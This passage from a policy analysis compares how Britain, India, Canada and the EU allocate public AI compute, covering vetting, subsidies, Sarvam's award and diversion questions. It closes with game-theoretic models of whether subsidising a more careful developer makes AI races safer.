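UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), a larger call that ran from June to July 2026, reused the four criteria with small changes. It had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five awards of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. Each applicant had to review up to five rival proposals, and UKRI automatically rejected anyone who failed to do so on time. To stop applicants from marking down direct competitors, UKRI divided them into pools so that the scores they gave could not affect their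 own ranking. It then sorted proposals into three tiers and chose partly at random among the strong ones when there wasn't enough compute for all. UKRI and BIST officials made the final decision.

The 2026 application form has a section on "trusted research and innovation", roughly the British term for research security. Reviewers don't score this section. Applicants must also list every team member who will use the machine, so UKRI at least knows who its users are.

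Universities pay nothing, but subsidy law limits how much of a company's project the award may cover. A small firm can receive up to 70% of its eligible costs as compute for industrial research, or 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. A firm that receives £700,000 of compute for industrial research must therefore spend at least £300,000 of its own on the project. This should discourage firms that have no serious plan, but it is less useful against misuse because a well-funded bad actor can also pay its share.

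Successful teams have six or twelve months to use their hours, with quotas to prevent them from all running jobs at once. UKRI and BIST can suspend access if an urgent national need arises. This follows a Roadmap principle that AIRR should be used quickly in emergencies such as public health threats. The power would let officials move compute to a protective project within days, without waiting for other awards to expire.

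### Start-ups that the government considers strategic

Start-ups have a separate route to compute through Sovereign AI, a government unit with £500 million that works like a venture capital fund. The unit aims to build up British AI companies and reduce the country's reliance on a few foreign ones. According to its *Offer Beyond Investment*, it offers compute to "a small number of strategically significant AI companies". It has four criteria: strategic relevance to the UK, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for compute.

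The list has no separate ethics criterion, though companies must pass due diligence checks before the deal and obey the law, including copyright law. The unit's priority areas include "trust & assurance", which could cover protective work, and dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. A programme that seeks out dual-use companies is selecting for strategic value rather than low risk, although a government has legitimate reasons to support its defence industry.

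The unit announced its first six compute recipients in April 2026: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups* lists their fields as biological models, simulated worlds, infrastructure for running AI models, AI agents, engineering biology and national security. Prima Mente uses AI to study brain diseases such as Alzheimer's. Cosine builds coding agents for defence and other customers that cannot use foreign models. Each of the six firms could receive up to a million GPU-hours. The unit was also talking to about 30 others.

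Sovereign AI also obtained a right of first refusal from some of the six, which gives it an option to invest later. This addresses value capture, because the public may share in the profits if a company succeeds with public compute. But it also gives the unit a financial interest in those companies, since awarding them more compute could make its options more valuable even if another applicant would use the hours better.

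### How scarce the compute is

In June 2026 the unit doubled the compute available to start-ups. It had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The average request was about 335,000 hours.

Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would produce 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if they ran for all 8,760 hours. At that rate, meeting every request would take about 17 months, with no time left for universities, government bodies or maintenance. At a more realistic 80% utilisation, it would take 21 months.

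The start-ups were offered far less than this. The first six awards came to at most 6 million hours, about an eleventh of the requests. Sovereign AI doubled its allocation without stating the size, but Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* puts the value of start-up access at about £20 million a year. If a GPU-hour is worth between £2 and £4, that is 5 to 10 million hours, or 10 to 20 million after the doubling. Even the upper figure is less than a third of what applicants requested.

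These requests overstate what the companies would buy, because the hours are free and applicants have an incentive to ask for more. Some of the 200 proposals were presumably also weak. Still, the total shows that officials must reject most requests or cut them heavily.

This shortage is recent. Salmon reports that London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated AIRR's first phase for BIST, found that capacity had met demand. The consultancy added that demand was starting to strain the system as start-ups and others received new allocations. As the machines fill up, awards to start-ups begin to take computing time away from scientists, and the allocator's judgement matters much more.

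London Economics also reported that universities ran 414 projects and that about two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report on the UK's AI compute investments more broadly estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending. These results are encouraging, but users of a free service have an interest in praising it, and a survey of recipients can't show what they would have done without AIRR. As with NAIRR, comparing recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out would be a better test, and selecting recipients partly at random would make the comparison fairer.

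Estimates of national demand are harder to believe. Another consultancy, Technopolis, put the UK's current use of AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand for advanced compute. Even 15% of the lower total is about 5 billion hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can produce in a year. Either the two estimates measure different things or at least one is badly wrong, so they are a poor basis for deciding how much compute to buy.

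### Programme directors and discretion

Clifford's Action Plan recommended "AIRR programme directors" with "significant autonomy", who could quickly give large amounts of compute to projects of national importance. It based the role on DARPA, the US defence research agency, and ARIA, its British counterpart for high-risk civilian research. Both appoint specialists to run programmes and let them choose projects, whereas a conventional funder would ask a committee to rank proposals.

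Clifford argued that compute has little effect when many projects each get a small share. A GPT-4-sized training run of about 19 million GPU-hours would use 40% of a year's capacity on AIRR's Isambard-AI supercomputer. If the year's hours were instead divided equally among 414 projects, each would receive about 115,000, enough for much useful science but not for a large general model. Allocating the hours requires deciding whether one large project is worth more than 160 smaller ones, and a panel that scores each proposal separately isn't well placed to do so.

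A director can also support an idea that would divide a panel. Reviewers tend to prefer conventional proposals, and one sceptic can block an unusual one. A director who knows engineering biology well might also be better than a panel of generalists at spotting a dangerous project, if the job includes looking for danger.

Speed is a weaker argument for letting directors decide. UKRI closed its open access call on 17 July 2026 and allowed projects to start from 24 August, less than six weeks later. Peer review can be quick if the funder sets tight deadlines and requires applicants to do the reviewing.

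The main drawback of discretion is that outsiders can't easily tell good judgement from favouritism. The British AI industry is small, so any specialist qualified to run a programme will know many of the applicants. A director who backs a former colleague may be right about the project, but without scores or written reasons nobody can check. Lobbying also gets easier when a company has to persuade only one person. And directors who build their reputations on breakthroughs have little reason to refuse a brilliant but risky proposal.

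Some safeguards would not slow the process much. The government could require directors to declare their interests, publish short reasons for each large award and report its results. It could also limit directors' terms and require a second person to approve awards above a certain size. These measures would not prevent every bad decision, but they would let others see a pattern.

In DSIT's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government accepted the recommendation to appoint programme directors, but promised only "mission-focused plans" for allocating compute. The Roadmap that followed set out the principles of "Big bets over small wins" and "Inclusivity, but not equality", meaning that anyone may apply but officials will concentrate compute on the strongest plans. The account of compute in DSIT's progress update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) covered new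 machines and cloud capacity but did not mention programme directors.

The Roadmap instead gives discretion to two organisations, Sovereign AI and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Each gets a share of AIRR to allocate as it sees fit. The Roadmap expects both to remain accountable for their use of the compute but doesn't explain how. For everyone else, the move to peer review and partly random selection has left officials with less discretion over who gets compute than Clifford's plan would have given them.

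### The response to the Future of Compute Review

AIRR grew out of the Future of Compute Review, an independent report to the government in 2023. Before its publication, a group of AI governance experts submitted evidence to the review, titled *Future of compute review*. They recommended both more compute for academics, especially those working on safety and beneficial uses, and closer monitoring of the largest AI projects.

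The review took up the first idea and largely ignored the second. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues called this a missed opportunity in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. The five signatories worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and OpenAI. They pointed out that the review gave the new risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and made no practical recommendation about them. Its discussion of security was mainly about protecting the computing infrastructure, which would not stop an approved user from building something harmful.

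Their first proposal was tiered access, with stricter duties for larger awards, as Heim and Anderljung had suggested for NAIRR. AIRR has adopted part of this. Applicants for large awards must address ethics, and panels or peers examine their answers. But within the open access call, the duties do not increase with the size of the award, and a request for 1.4 million GPU-hours is assessed on the same four criteria as one for 50,000. Nor do the duties vary by field, so engineering biology, where a comparatively small model might be dangerous, is treated the same as materials science.

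Tiered review would apply to more awards in Britain than in the American pilot. Every award in the AI for Science call would exceed a threshold of 1% of GPT-4's training compute. The government could add a misuse review to these few large projects without burdening the hundreds of small ones.

Under the second proposal, AI companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and perhaps eventually need a licence for them. The third would have made compute providers check the identity and record of customers who buy very large amounts, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. In January 2025 the government said it would consult on legislation to address critical risks from the most powerful models. Neither proposal is among the ten actions in the Compute Roadmap, published six months later. AIRR's operators already know who its users are, but DSIT expects public machines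 to provide only a small share of the country's compute, and the two proposals were mainly about the rest, which is privately owned.

Finally, Whittlestone and colleagues wanted AIRR, like NAIRR, to give academics access to companies' models as well as to chips. AIRR's research calls provide GPU-hours but no money, so a team can run models whose weights are public but can't use an award to pay for access to a proprietary model. University researchers who want to study a company's closed model still need the company's permission and another source of funds. The government's AISI can use its own share of AIRR to test advanced models and look for ways to make them fail.

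## India, Canada and the European Union: subsidised compute for companies and researchers

India subsidises compute by paying part of the bill when approved users rent AI chips from private companies. NAIRR and AIRR give universities free computing time, but an Indian user normally pays at least 60% of the price. The scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, about $1.25 billion at the time. The largest share, ₹45.6 billion, is for compute, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (a crore is ten million). Canada also subsidises compute purchases, while the European Union (EU) offers free time on public supercomputers.

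### How India enlists private providers

The Indian government expected building its own data centres to take too long, a senior official said in Hindustan Times' *AI mission crosses 34K GPU capacity*. In August 2024 it invited cloud companies to bid to supply compute instead. Nineteen bid and ten passed the technical review, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's press release *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

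For each type of chip, the lowest bid set the price, and any other qualified bidder could supply that chip by matching that price. The suppliers own the chips. IndiaAI, the ministry unit that runs the scheme, sends them approved customers and pays up to 40% of those customers' bills.

The lowest bid for an Nvidia H100 SXM on a six-month reservation was ₹139 an hour. The ministry listed the market price as ₹400.50. With the full subsidy, the customer pays ₹83.40 an hour, or about one dollar.

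The bidding clearly produced low prices, but the listed market prices are a poor guide to how low. For eight H100s rented together, the same table gives a market price of ₹10,265 an hour, or ₹1,283 per chip, which is about three times the market price it lists for a single chip. Fast connections between the chips would explain part of that increase, but hardly all of it. The ministry's discounts of 65% for one chip and 89% for eight therefore depend as much on its choice of list price as on the bids.

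The average prices are also confusing. A parliamentary reply from the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house, gives ₹115 per GPU-hour as the average lowest bid. Hindustan Times calls the same figure the market rate and reports ₹67 after subsidy. Both averages include much weaker chips, such as Nvidia's L4, which cost ₹50 an hour before any subsidy, so the chips needed to train a large model cost more than the advertised average.

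### Who may apply and who approves

Researchers, students, start-ups, small firms and government bodies can apply. Researchers generally need at least five papers with at least five citations each (an h-index of five or more), according to *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Start-ups need official recognition and some experience with AI.

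Suppose a start-up wants to build a speech recogniser for Tamil. It logs in to the compute portal with a government digital identity and uploads its documents, which officials verify. It then submits a proposal describing its technical approach, the expected impact and the services it needs. IndiaAI automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours. Larger requests go to a committee, which publishes its decisions on the 10th of each month for requests received by the 25th of the previous month, so a decision takes between two and six weeks. The start-up must begin using the chips within 30 days and pays its share of the cost directly to the provider.

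Once officials verify a user, it can get almost 5,000 GPU-hours without anyone assessing its project. This is far less than the 19 million hours in the GPT-4 estimate, but enough to fine-tune many open models. Requiring users to verify their identity and pay part of the bill should deter some abuse. IndiaAI also promises secure logins, restrictions on network addresses and regular audits. Of these measures, only the audits could reveal that an approved user was doing something other than what it had proposed.

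Companies that want to build large models apply through a separate call. MeitY's criteria cover the team, technical approach, timetable, uses, ethics, long-term viability and finances. The ethics criterion requires applicants to obey data-protection and information-technology law and to reduce bias, but it does not mention misuse of the finished model. MeitY said it would assess proposals in the order it received them, which favours teams that were ready early.

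The mission funds protective research through a separate programme. Its first eight projects include methods for making a model forget particular information and a toolkit for auditing algorithms, and a later call for proposals covered tools for stress-testing models and detecting deepfakes. The programme receives only about 0.2% of the mission's budget, according to veda.ng, a website that analysed the mission's parliamentary disclosures. India's compute subsidy therefore does little to prioritise protective technologies.

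### Sarvam's award

The best-documented award went to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru that trains models for Indian languages. It received 4,096 H100 SXM chips from the provider Yotta for about six months. The total bill was ₹2.47 billion and the subsidy ₹987 million, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a news report based on IndiaAI's data.

These figures fit the published price. Running 4,096 chips for 180 days takes 17.7 million GPU-hours, which cost ₹2.46 billion at ₹139 an hour. The market cost in the table uses the ministry's list price, so it is probably too high.

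| | Per GPU-hour | Whole award |
|---|---|---|
| Listed market cost | ₹400.50 | about ₹7.1 billion |
| Price under the scheme | ₹139 | ₹2.47 billion |
| Government subsidy | ₹55.60 | ₹0.99 billion |
| Sarvam's payment | ₹83.40 | ₹1.48 billion |

The award is almost as large as the GPT-4 estimate and nearly 18 times the largest single award to a British start-up. It would be subject to tiered review under any plausible threshold.

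Sources disagree about how much other model developers receive. In Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, a person familiar with the scheme said that the government covers all of these developers' compute costs and that the 40% limit applies only to other work. A briefing from PIB, the government's press office, puts the subsidy at up to 25%. Sarvam's subsidy was exactly 40% of its bill, and its co-founder Pratyush Kumar gives the same rate for about 20 supported start-ups.

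### Chips on offer and chips in use

The number of chips on offer grew quickly past the government's target of 10,000. MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) announced more than three times that number in May 2025, and by June 2026 the total had passed 45,000.

Far fewer chips are in use. The Economic Times, as relayed by veda.ng, reported on a letter from IndiaAI to its providers, which had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were running 7,418. In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution counted 15,114 GPUs in use out of about 40,000, with just over 300 users. The 15,114 may include GPUs that IndiaAI had assigned but users had left idle.

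The Takshashila Institution suspects that bureaucracy is the reason thousands of chips in India are idle. An official quoted in *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges in building indigenous technology* (Aryan, 2025) said instead that India has few research projects that need large amounts of compute. The official's explanation is more convincing, because India's wait of two to six weeks is inconvenient, but NAIRR can take three months and still attracts applicants. Price may matter too. British start-ups requested 67 million free GPU-hours in three months, whereas Indian users have to pay for most of what they use.

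The government is now changing the terms because providers bought these chips expecting customers. Officials said in October 2026 that providers would be able to sell spare capacity to anyone in the world at commercial rates (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, Business Standard, 2026). In the next bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of GPU time in advance and give it to applicants as they come forward.

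This would transfer the risk of idle chips to taxpayers. Ten thousand chips running for five years provide 438 million GPU-hours. The government would pay ₹25 billion for those hours at the ₹57 an hour that the official quoted for Intel's Gaudi 2. At ₹168 an hour for AMD's MI300X, it would pay ₹74 billion, well over the mission's compute budget. The net cost would also depend heavily on how much the government recovers from users.

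### The dispute over concentration

By March 2026 IndiaAI had approved 190 projects, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. Government bodies had 78, start-ups and small firms had 76, and researchers and students had 36. In August the total reached 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU-hours, an average of about 39,000 per project, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

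Those figures evidently leave out the largest awards, since Sarvam's alone was nearly twice the August total, so they make the distribution look broader than it was. IndiaAI's portal page *Number of Our Users* put the total subsidy at ₹13.3 billion in May 2026. Even if all 237 projects used Nvidia's B200, at ₹323 an hour, a 40% subsidy on their hours would come to only ₹1.2 billion. Most of the remaining 90% presumably went to model developers.

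The allocation was even more concentrated at the start. In mid-2025, Sarvam had 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs IndiaAI had allocated. By September, four model developers had 8,000 to 9,000, and the official Aryan quoted knew of no other large users.

The government argues that India needs its own models because foreign ones leave it dependent on other countries and may serve its languages and cultures less well. It has chosen 20 projects from more than 500 proposals. The average award of 39,000 hours would not be enough for them to train large models. The investment firm Bernstein complained that the government had spread its money too thinly across a handful of start-ups to matter globally, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint about concentration.

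Critics doubt that officials should choose companies at all. Harish Mehta, a veteran of the Indian software industry, argues in Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?* that a language model needs constant improvement and that the people who improve it can leave. Unlike a road, which a government can own for decades, a model it paid for may soon be out of date. The technology executive Jaspreet Bindra, quoted by Raj in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*, would prefer shared infrastructure to national champions. The government may also take 1–2% of Sarvam through convertible debt issued in return for the subsidy, which would give it a financial interest in the company's success, as the British start-up unit has in some of its recipients.

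With so many chips idle, Sarvam's award probably did not prevent other Indian users from getting compute. But it used public money that could have paid for engineers or a larger discount for universities, for example. The objection to concentration will become stronger if demand catches up with supply.

Results so far are mixed. Sarvam set out to build a model with 120 billion parameters (another word for weights) and released one with 105 billion in February 2026. Soket AI promised a 120-billion-parameter model within a year of its selection in May 2025, but the model it presented in 2026 has 26 billion. A smaller model can be more useful than a larger one, so these shortfalls are weak evidence of failure. The ministry could measure additionality by finding out how many of the teams it rejected built their models anyway. The August reply instead reports 62 prototypes and 20 working applications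 from hackathons and innovation contests.

### A test of diversion

In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for paying customers. It offered six Chinese models and one of Sarvam's own, according to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026). Critics asked whether the company was using chips subsidised for Indian models to sell access to Chinese ones.

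Kumar replied that Token Factory ran entirely on chips that Sarvam had obtained privately, and that the company had used the subsidised chips to train its own model. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said in NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* that the ministry saw no misuse "based on what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience of the service. He also argued that AI companies need revenue and that hosting open models in India keeps data in the country.

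Sarvam's account may well be true, but a recipient's own word is weak evidence about whether it diverted compute. The provider's traffic records could be stronger evidence, since they can help show whether the subsidised chips were serving customers. Krishnan said in Asianet Newsable's *Govt Finds No Misuse of IndiaAI Mission Support Given to Sarvam AI* that the government is still supporting Sarvam's work on a trillion-parameter model, so it still has reason to check for diversion.

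A subsidy can also help a commercial service even if no subsidised compute is diverted to it. If Sarvam would have trained its model anyway, the award worked like cash, leaving the company with up to ₹987 million to spend on chips for customers. Subsidised work will be harder to separate from commercial service if the ministry carries out its plan to subsidise inference as well as training, because subsidised chips could then legitimately serve paying customers.

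In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that Sarvam must be accountable for its public support but blame government policy for its commercial choices. They want India to judge its progress by the depth of its AI industry rather than by the number of companies selected or the compute they receive.

### Canada's refunds and Europe's AI Factories

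Canada leaves more of the choice of provider to the company. Its AI Compute Access Fund opened in 2025 with up to C$300 million for firms with fewer than 500 employees. It refunds up to two-thirds of their spending on cloud compute supplied from Canada and up to half of their spending on compute supplied from abroad. At the maximum rates, foreign compute would have to be a third cheaper to cost the firm the same.

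These rates direct money to Canadian data centres but do not favour careful users. Refunds also give an advantage to firms that already have cash or credit, since firms must pay the provider before the government reimburses them. Unlike India, Canada does not negotiate a common price, so providers may capture part of the subsidy by raising prices, as with cash grants.

The EU's AI Factories are centres built around public supercomputers, with staff who help companies use them. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU and participating countries, coordinates access. Start-ups and small firms can use the machines free of charge for research and innovation. Newcomers apply through the Playground route. The Fast Lane route offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and the Large Scale route offers more. Scientists apply through separate calls.

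EuroHPC limits this free access to civilian work and expects applicants to follow the EU's ethical principles for AI. Indian and British practice is very different. Soket AI listed defence among the intended uses of its model, and Britain's start-up unit seeks out companies whose products have military uses. But EuroHPC's rule applies to a project's stated purpose, and a general model trained for civilian work may later be useful to an army.

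### Buying compute or building machines

Subsidising private providers can add compute quickly. India invited bids in August 2024, and providers had installed over 17,300 GPUs by the middle of 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Britain's newest national supercomputer, by contrast, was announced in June 2026 and isn't due until 2030. Public projects can also be fast, and the expansion at Cambridge took less than a year because the site already existed.

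A subsidy also lets the same public money support more computing than free access would. Under India's scheme, the ₹139 that would fund one free H100-hour supports two and a half hours if users pay 60%. This is a gain only if users do more work than they would have done at full price. A university group with no money cannot use a 40% discount, however good its project, but it could get free time on a public supercomputer.

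The Takshashila Institution proposes vouchers that users could spend with any cloud provider that meets common technical standards. Users would get access to chips almost immediately and could move their work easily between providers. In return, they would have to release the resulting models and data openly. The vouchers would reduce dependence on individual companies, but they would also remove much of the vetting, and anyone could use the released models.

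Operators of public machines can watch for misuse more directly than a ministry that subsidises private supply, because they set up each account, schedule jobs and keep the usage records. The ministry can see who has applied and how many hours it is paying for, but it needs the provider's cooperation to learn more. India could make access to usage records a condition of the subsidy, which would give its promised audits better evidence than the recipient's assurances.

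Low prices also give users a reason to resell compute. An Indian user who pays ₹83 for an hour that costs several times as much elsewhere could profit by secretly running jobs for others. Providers can now sell abroad, but officials say they must charge foreign customers more than the subsidised rate. Reselling free hours on a public machine would be even more profitable, but the machine's operator controls who can log in and can close an account immediately.

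## Subsidising the safer developer

An allocator might hope to make a race between AI companies safer by giving cheap compute to the most careful one. Most of the companies that receive public compute in Britain, India and Canada are well behind the leading AI developers, so helping one of them makes little difference to the leaders. If a government subsidised one of the leaders, though, the others would respond. Whether the subsidy made the race safer would depend on how the company used the compute and what its rivals did when it pulled ahead.

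In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study this problem with a mathematical model. They start from what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the safety tax, the extra cost of an AI system that does what people want over an equally capable one that does not. A developer that pays the tax has less to spend on winning the race.

### How the model works

Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. Higher performance improves the developer's chance of winning the race, and higher safety reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt all the developers. They all choose once, at the same time.

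| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xₚ and Xₛ | Compute that a developer uses for performance and for safety |
| r | Price of one unit of compute |
| p | Performance of the developer's system |
| s | Odds that the developer does not cause a disaster |
| B and A | How productive the developer is at performance and at safety |
| β and α | How strongly performance and safety respond to extra compute |
| θ | Size of the safety tax |
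| q | Probability that the developer wins |
| σ | Probability that nobody causes a disaster |
| d | Cost of a disaster to the developer, if winning is worth 1 |
| u | The developer's expected payoff |

Two equations turn compute into performance and safety:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

If α is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its odds of avoiding a disaster. The term p^(−θ) represents the safety tax. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves those odds unless the developer also spends more on safety. When θ is zero, there is no tax. θ can be negative if customers reject unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

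A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. With two developers, the first one's chance is:

q₁ = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Odds of s correspond to a probability of s / (1 + s), so odds of nine to one mean 90%. The probability that neither developer causes a disaster is:

σ = s₁ / (1 + s₁) × s₂ / (1 + s₂)

The first developer's expected payoff, with its own compute in the last term, is:

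u₁ = σ × q₁ − (1 − σ) × d₁ − r × (Xₛ + Xₚ)

A developer collects the prize only if it wins and no disaster happens. Its payoff is the expected prize minus the expected cost of a disaster and its compute bill.

Jensen and colleagues also examine a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster, which suits dangers that arise once a company deploys its system. The equation above is better suited to accidents that could happen in any laboratory. In both versions they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice.

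### Cheaper compute for everyone

Suppose that the developers are identical and pay the same price. Substituting the performance equation into the safety equation gives:

s = (A / B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

If compute gets cheaper and a developer multiplies both of its uses of compute by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so using more compute lowers those odds. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely in exactly this case.

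If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. When θ is 1.5, doubling both uses of compute multiplies the odds by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84, so a developer's odds fall from 9:1 to 7.6:1. When θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.19, so they rise from 9:1 to 10.7:1.

These figures hold each developer's split of compute fixed, so they show returns to scale rather than a full equilibrium. Suppose that θ is 1.5, a disaster is half as bad as winning is good, and each of two developers starts with half its compute going to safety and odds of nine to one. If the price halves, solving the equations gives odds of about 8.4 to one, with 54% of compute going to safety. Developers shift compute towards safety because the danger has grown, so the shift makes up for only part of the fall in the odds.

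Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how compute improves safety than on how it improves performance. They cite evidence that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow, but avoiding harmful answers is only loosely related to avoiding a disaster.

More recently, OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that increase applied to all of OpenAI's work, a one-sixth discount on its compute bill would cancel the extra cost. But θ describes how safety gets harder as systems become more capable, so measuring it would take a series of such figures.

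### Cheaper compute for one developer

An allocator could also charge different developers different prices. Cloud companies already do this, and Jensen and colleagues give OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example.

The allocator can make a disaster as unlikely as it likes by cutting the price of compute far enough for one developer. That developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, and it can then use its cheap compute for safety. This works only if d is greater than zero, because otherwise a rival with almost no chance of winning would have almost no reason to avoid a disaster.

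A smaller discount may do harm. Unless θ is low, safety initially worsens as one developer's price falls, and it recovers only when the discount is very large. In most of Jensen and colleagues' examples, the favoured developer pays half as much as its rival, a discount they don't consider extremely large. India's maximum subsidy of 40% is smaller.

A fixed grant of free compute works differently from a discount. If a large company would have bought more compute than the grant provides anyway, the grant is equivalent to cash, so under the payoff equation the company makes the same choices as before.

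The best recipient also depends on who is ahead. Suppose one developer gets more performance from the same compute (a higher B). When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety. Subsidising the stronger one widens its lead and eases some of the competitive pressure on it, whereas subsidising the weaker one narrows the gap and encourages both to cut corners. When θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and the main danger is that the weaker one will cut corners if it falls too far behind, so it may be better to subsidise the weaker one, at least if either developer could cause a disaster. At the highest values of θ in Jensen and colleagues' example, the best policy is to subsidise nobody.

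Their findings about careful developers are the most relevant to compute allocation. They mainly define a careful developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve (that A is low). In their example, one developer correctly believes that A is 10, while its rival thinks it is higher. If the rival is extremely overconfident and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is always safer than subsidising the rival. If the rival is only slightly overconfident, subsidising the rival may be safer.

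Jensen and colleagues also define a careful developer as one that expects to lose more from a disaster (a higher d). Here too, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer. This reduces the pressure on it to race, and its careful rival is less willing to compromise on safety to catch up. If the careful developer gets the subsidy instead, its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to compensate for those cuts.

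Jensen and colleagues conclude that subsidising a much more careful developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often be harmful. An allocator would therefore have to judge how much more careful one company is than another, which is harder than ranking them. Even when the more careful company is the better recipient, giving no subsidy may be better still.

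### Testing the assumptions

Jensen and colleagues tested these results numerically instead of proving them mathematically. Their program adjusts each developer's choice to the others' until no developer wants to change, and they ran it for many combinations of values. They accepted a claim if it held at every point they tested, so there could be exceptions at values they didn't try. The result about identical developers is the most secure, because the algebra explains why it holds.

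In the model, no developer can enter or leave the race. This matters most for the very large subsidy, which works by making rivals unable to compete, because real rivals could merge, find new investors or ask their own governments for help.

Later models suggest that the number of developers matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, adding firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

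The same threshold determines how extra resources affect safety. They always speed up the race, but they can make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. In Jensen and colleagues' model, by contrast, the effect of cheaper compute on identical developers depends only on θ, α and β. In an interview for the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would also concentrate power in a few companies.

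Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that catastrophe becomes more likely as more companies race. Gan simulates a period in which AI systems progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. The scenario is deliberately alarming, so the order of these percentages is more informative than their size.

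The model also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, so a developer with a secure lead gains nothing from higher performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result about a very large subsidy would not strictly hold if developers also wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake. Developers probably do, since a more capable system can earn more money even without a competitor.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can change their speed along the way and earn more as their systems improve. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. If the risk is high enough, the leader may race a certain distance past the safe level and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain restraint.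 A subsidised leader might therefore use its lead to slow down, but only if it takes the danger seriously.

Jensen and colleagues' model also assumes that the developers and the allocator know every developer's abilities and beliefs. Real developers know less about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint gets harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. But revealing capabilities can also backfire. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that it has two opposing effects, since rivals may learn that they are far apart or nearly level.

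For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants in a race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, but unsafe moves increased the chance of a personal setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often, and those ahead less often. This fits Jensen and colleagues' explanation of why a subsidy can make the recipient safer and its rival more dangerous. The support is weak, however, because the researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned hypotheses had failed, its statistical significance depended on how they set up the analysis, and unsafe moves put only the player who made them at risk.

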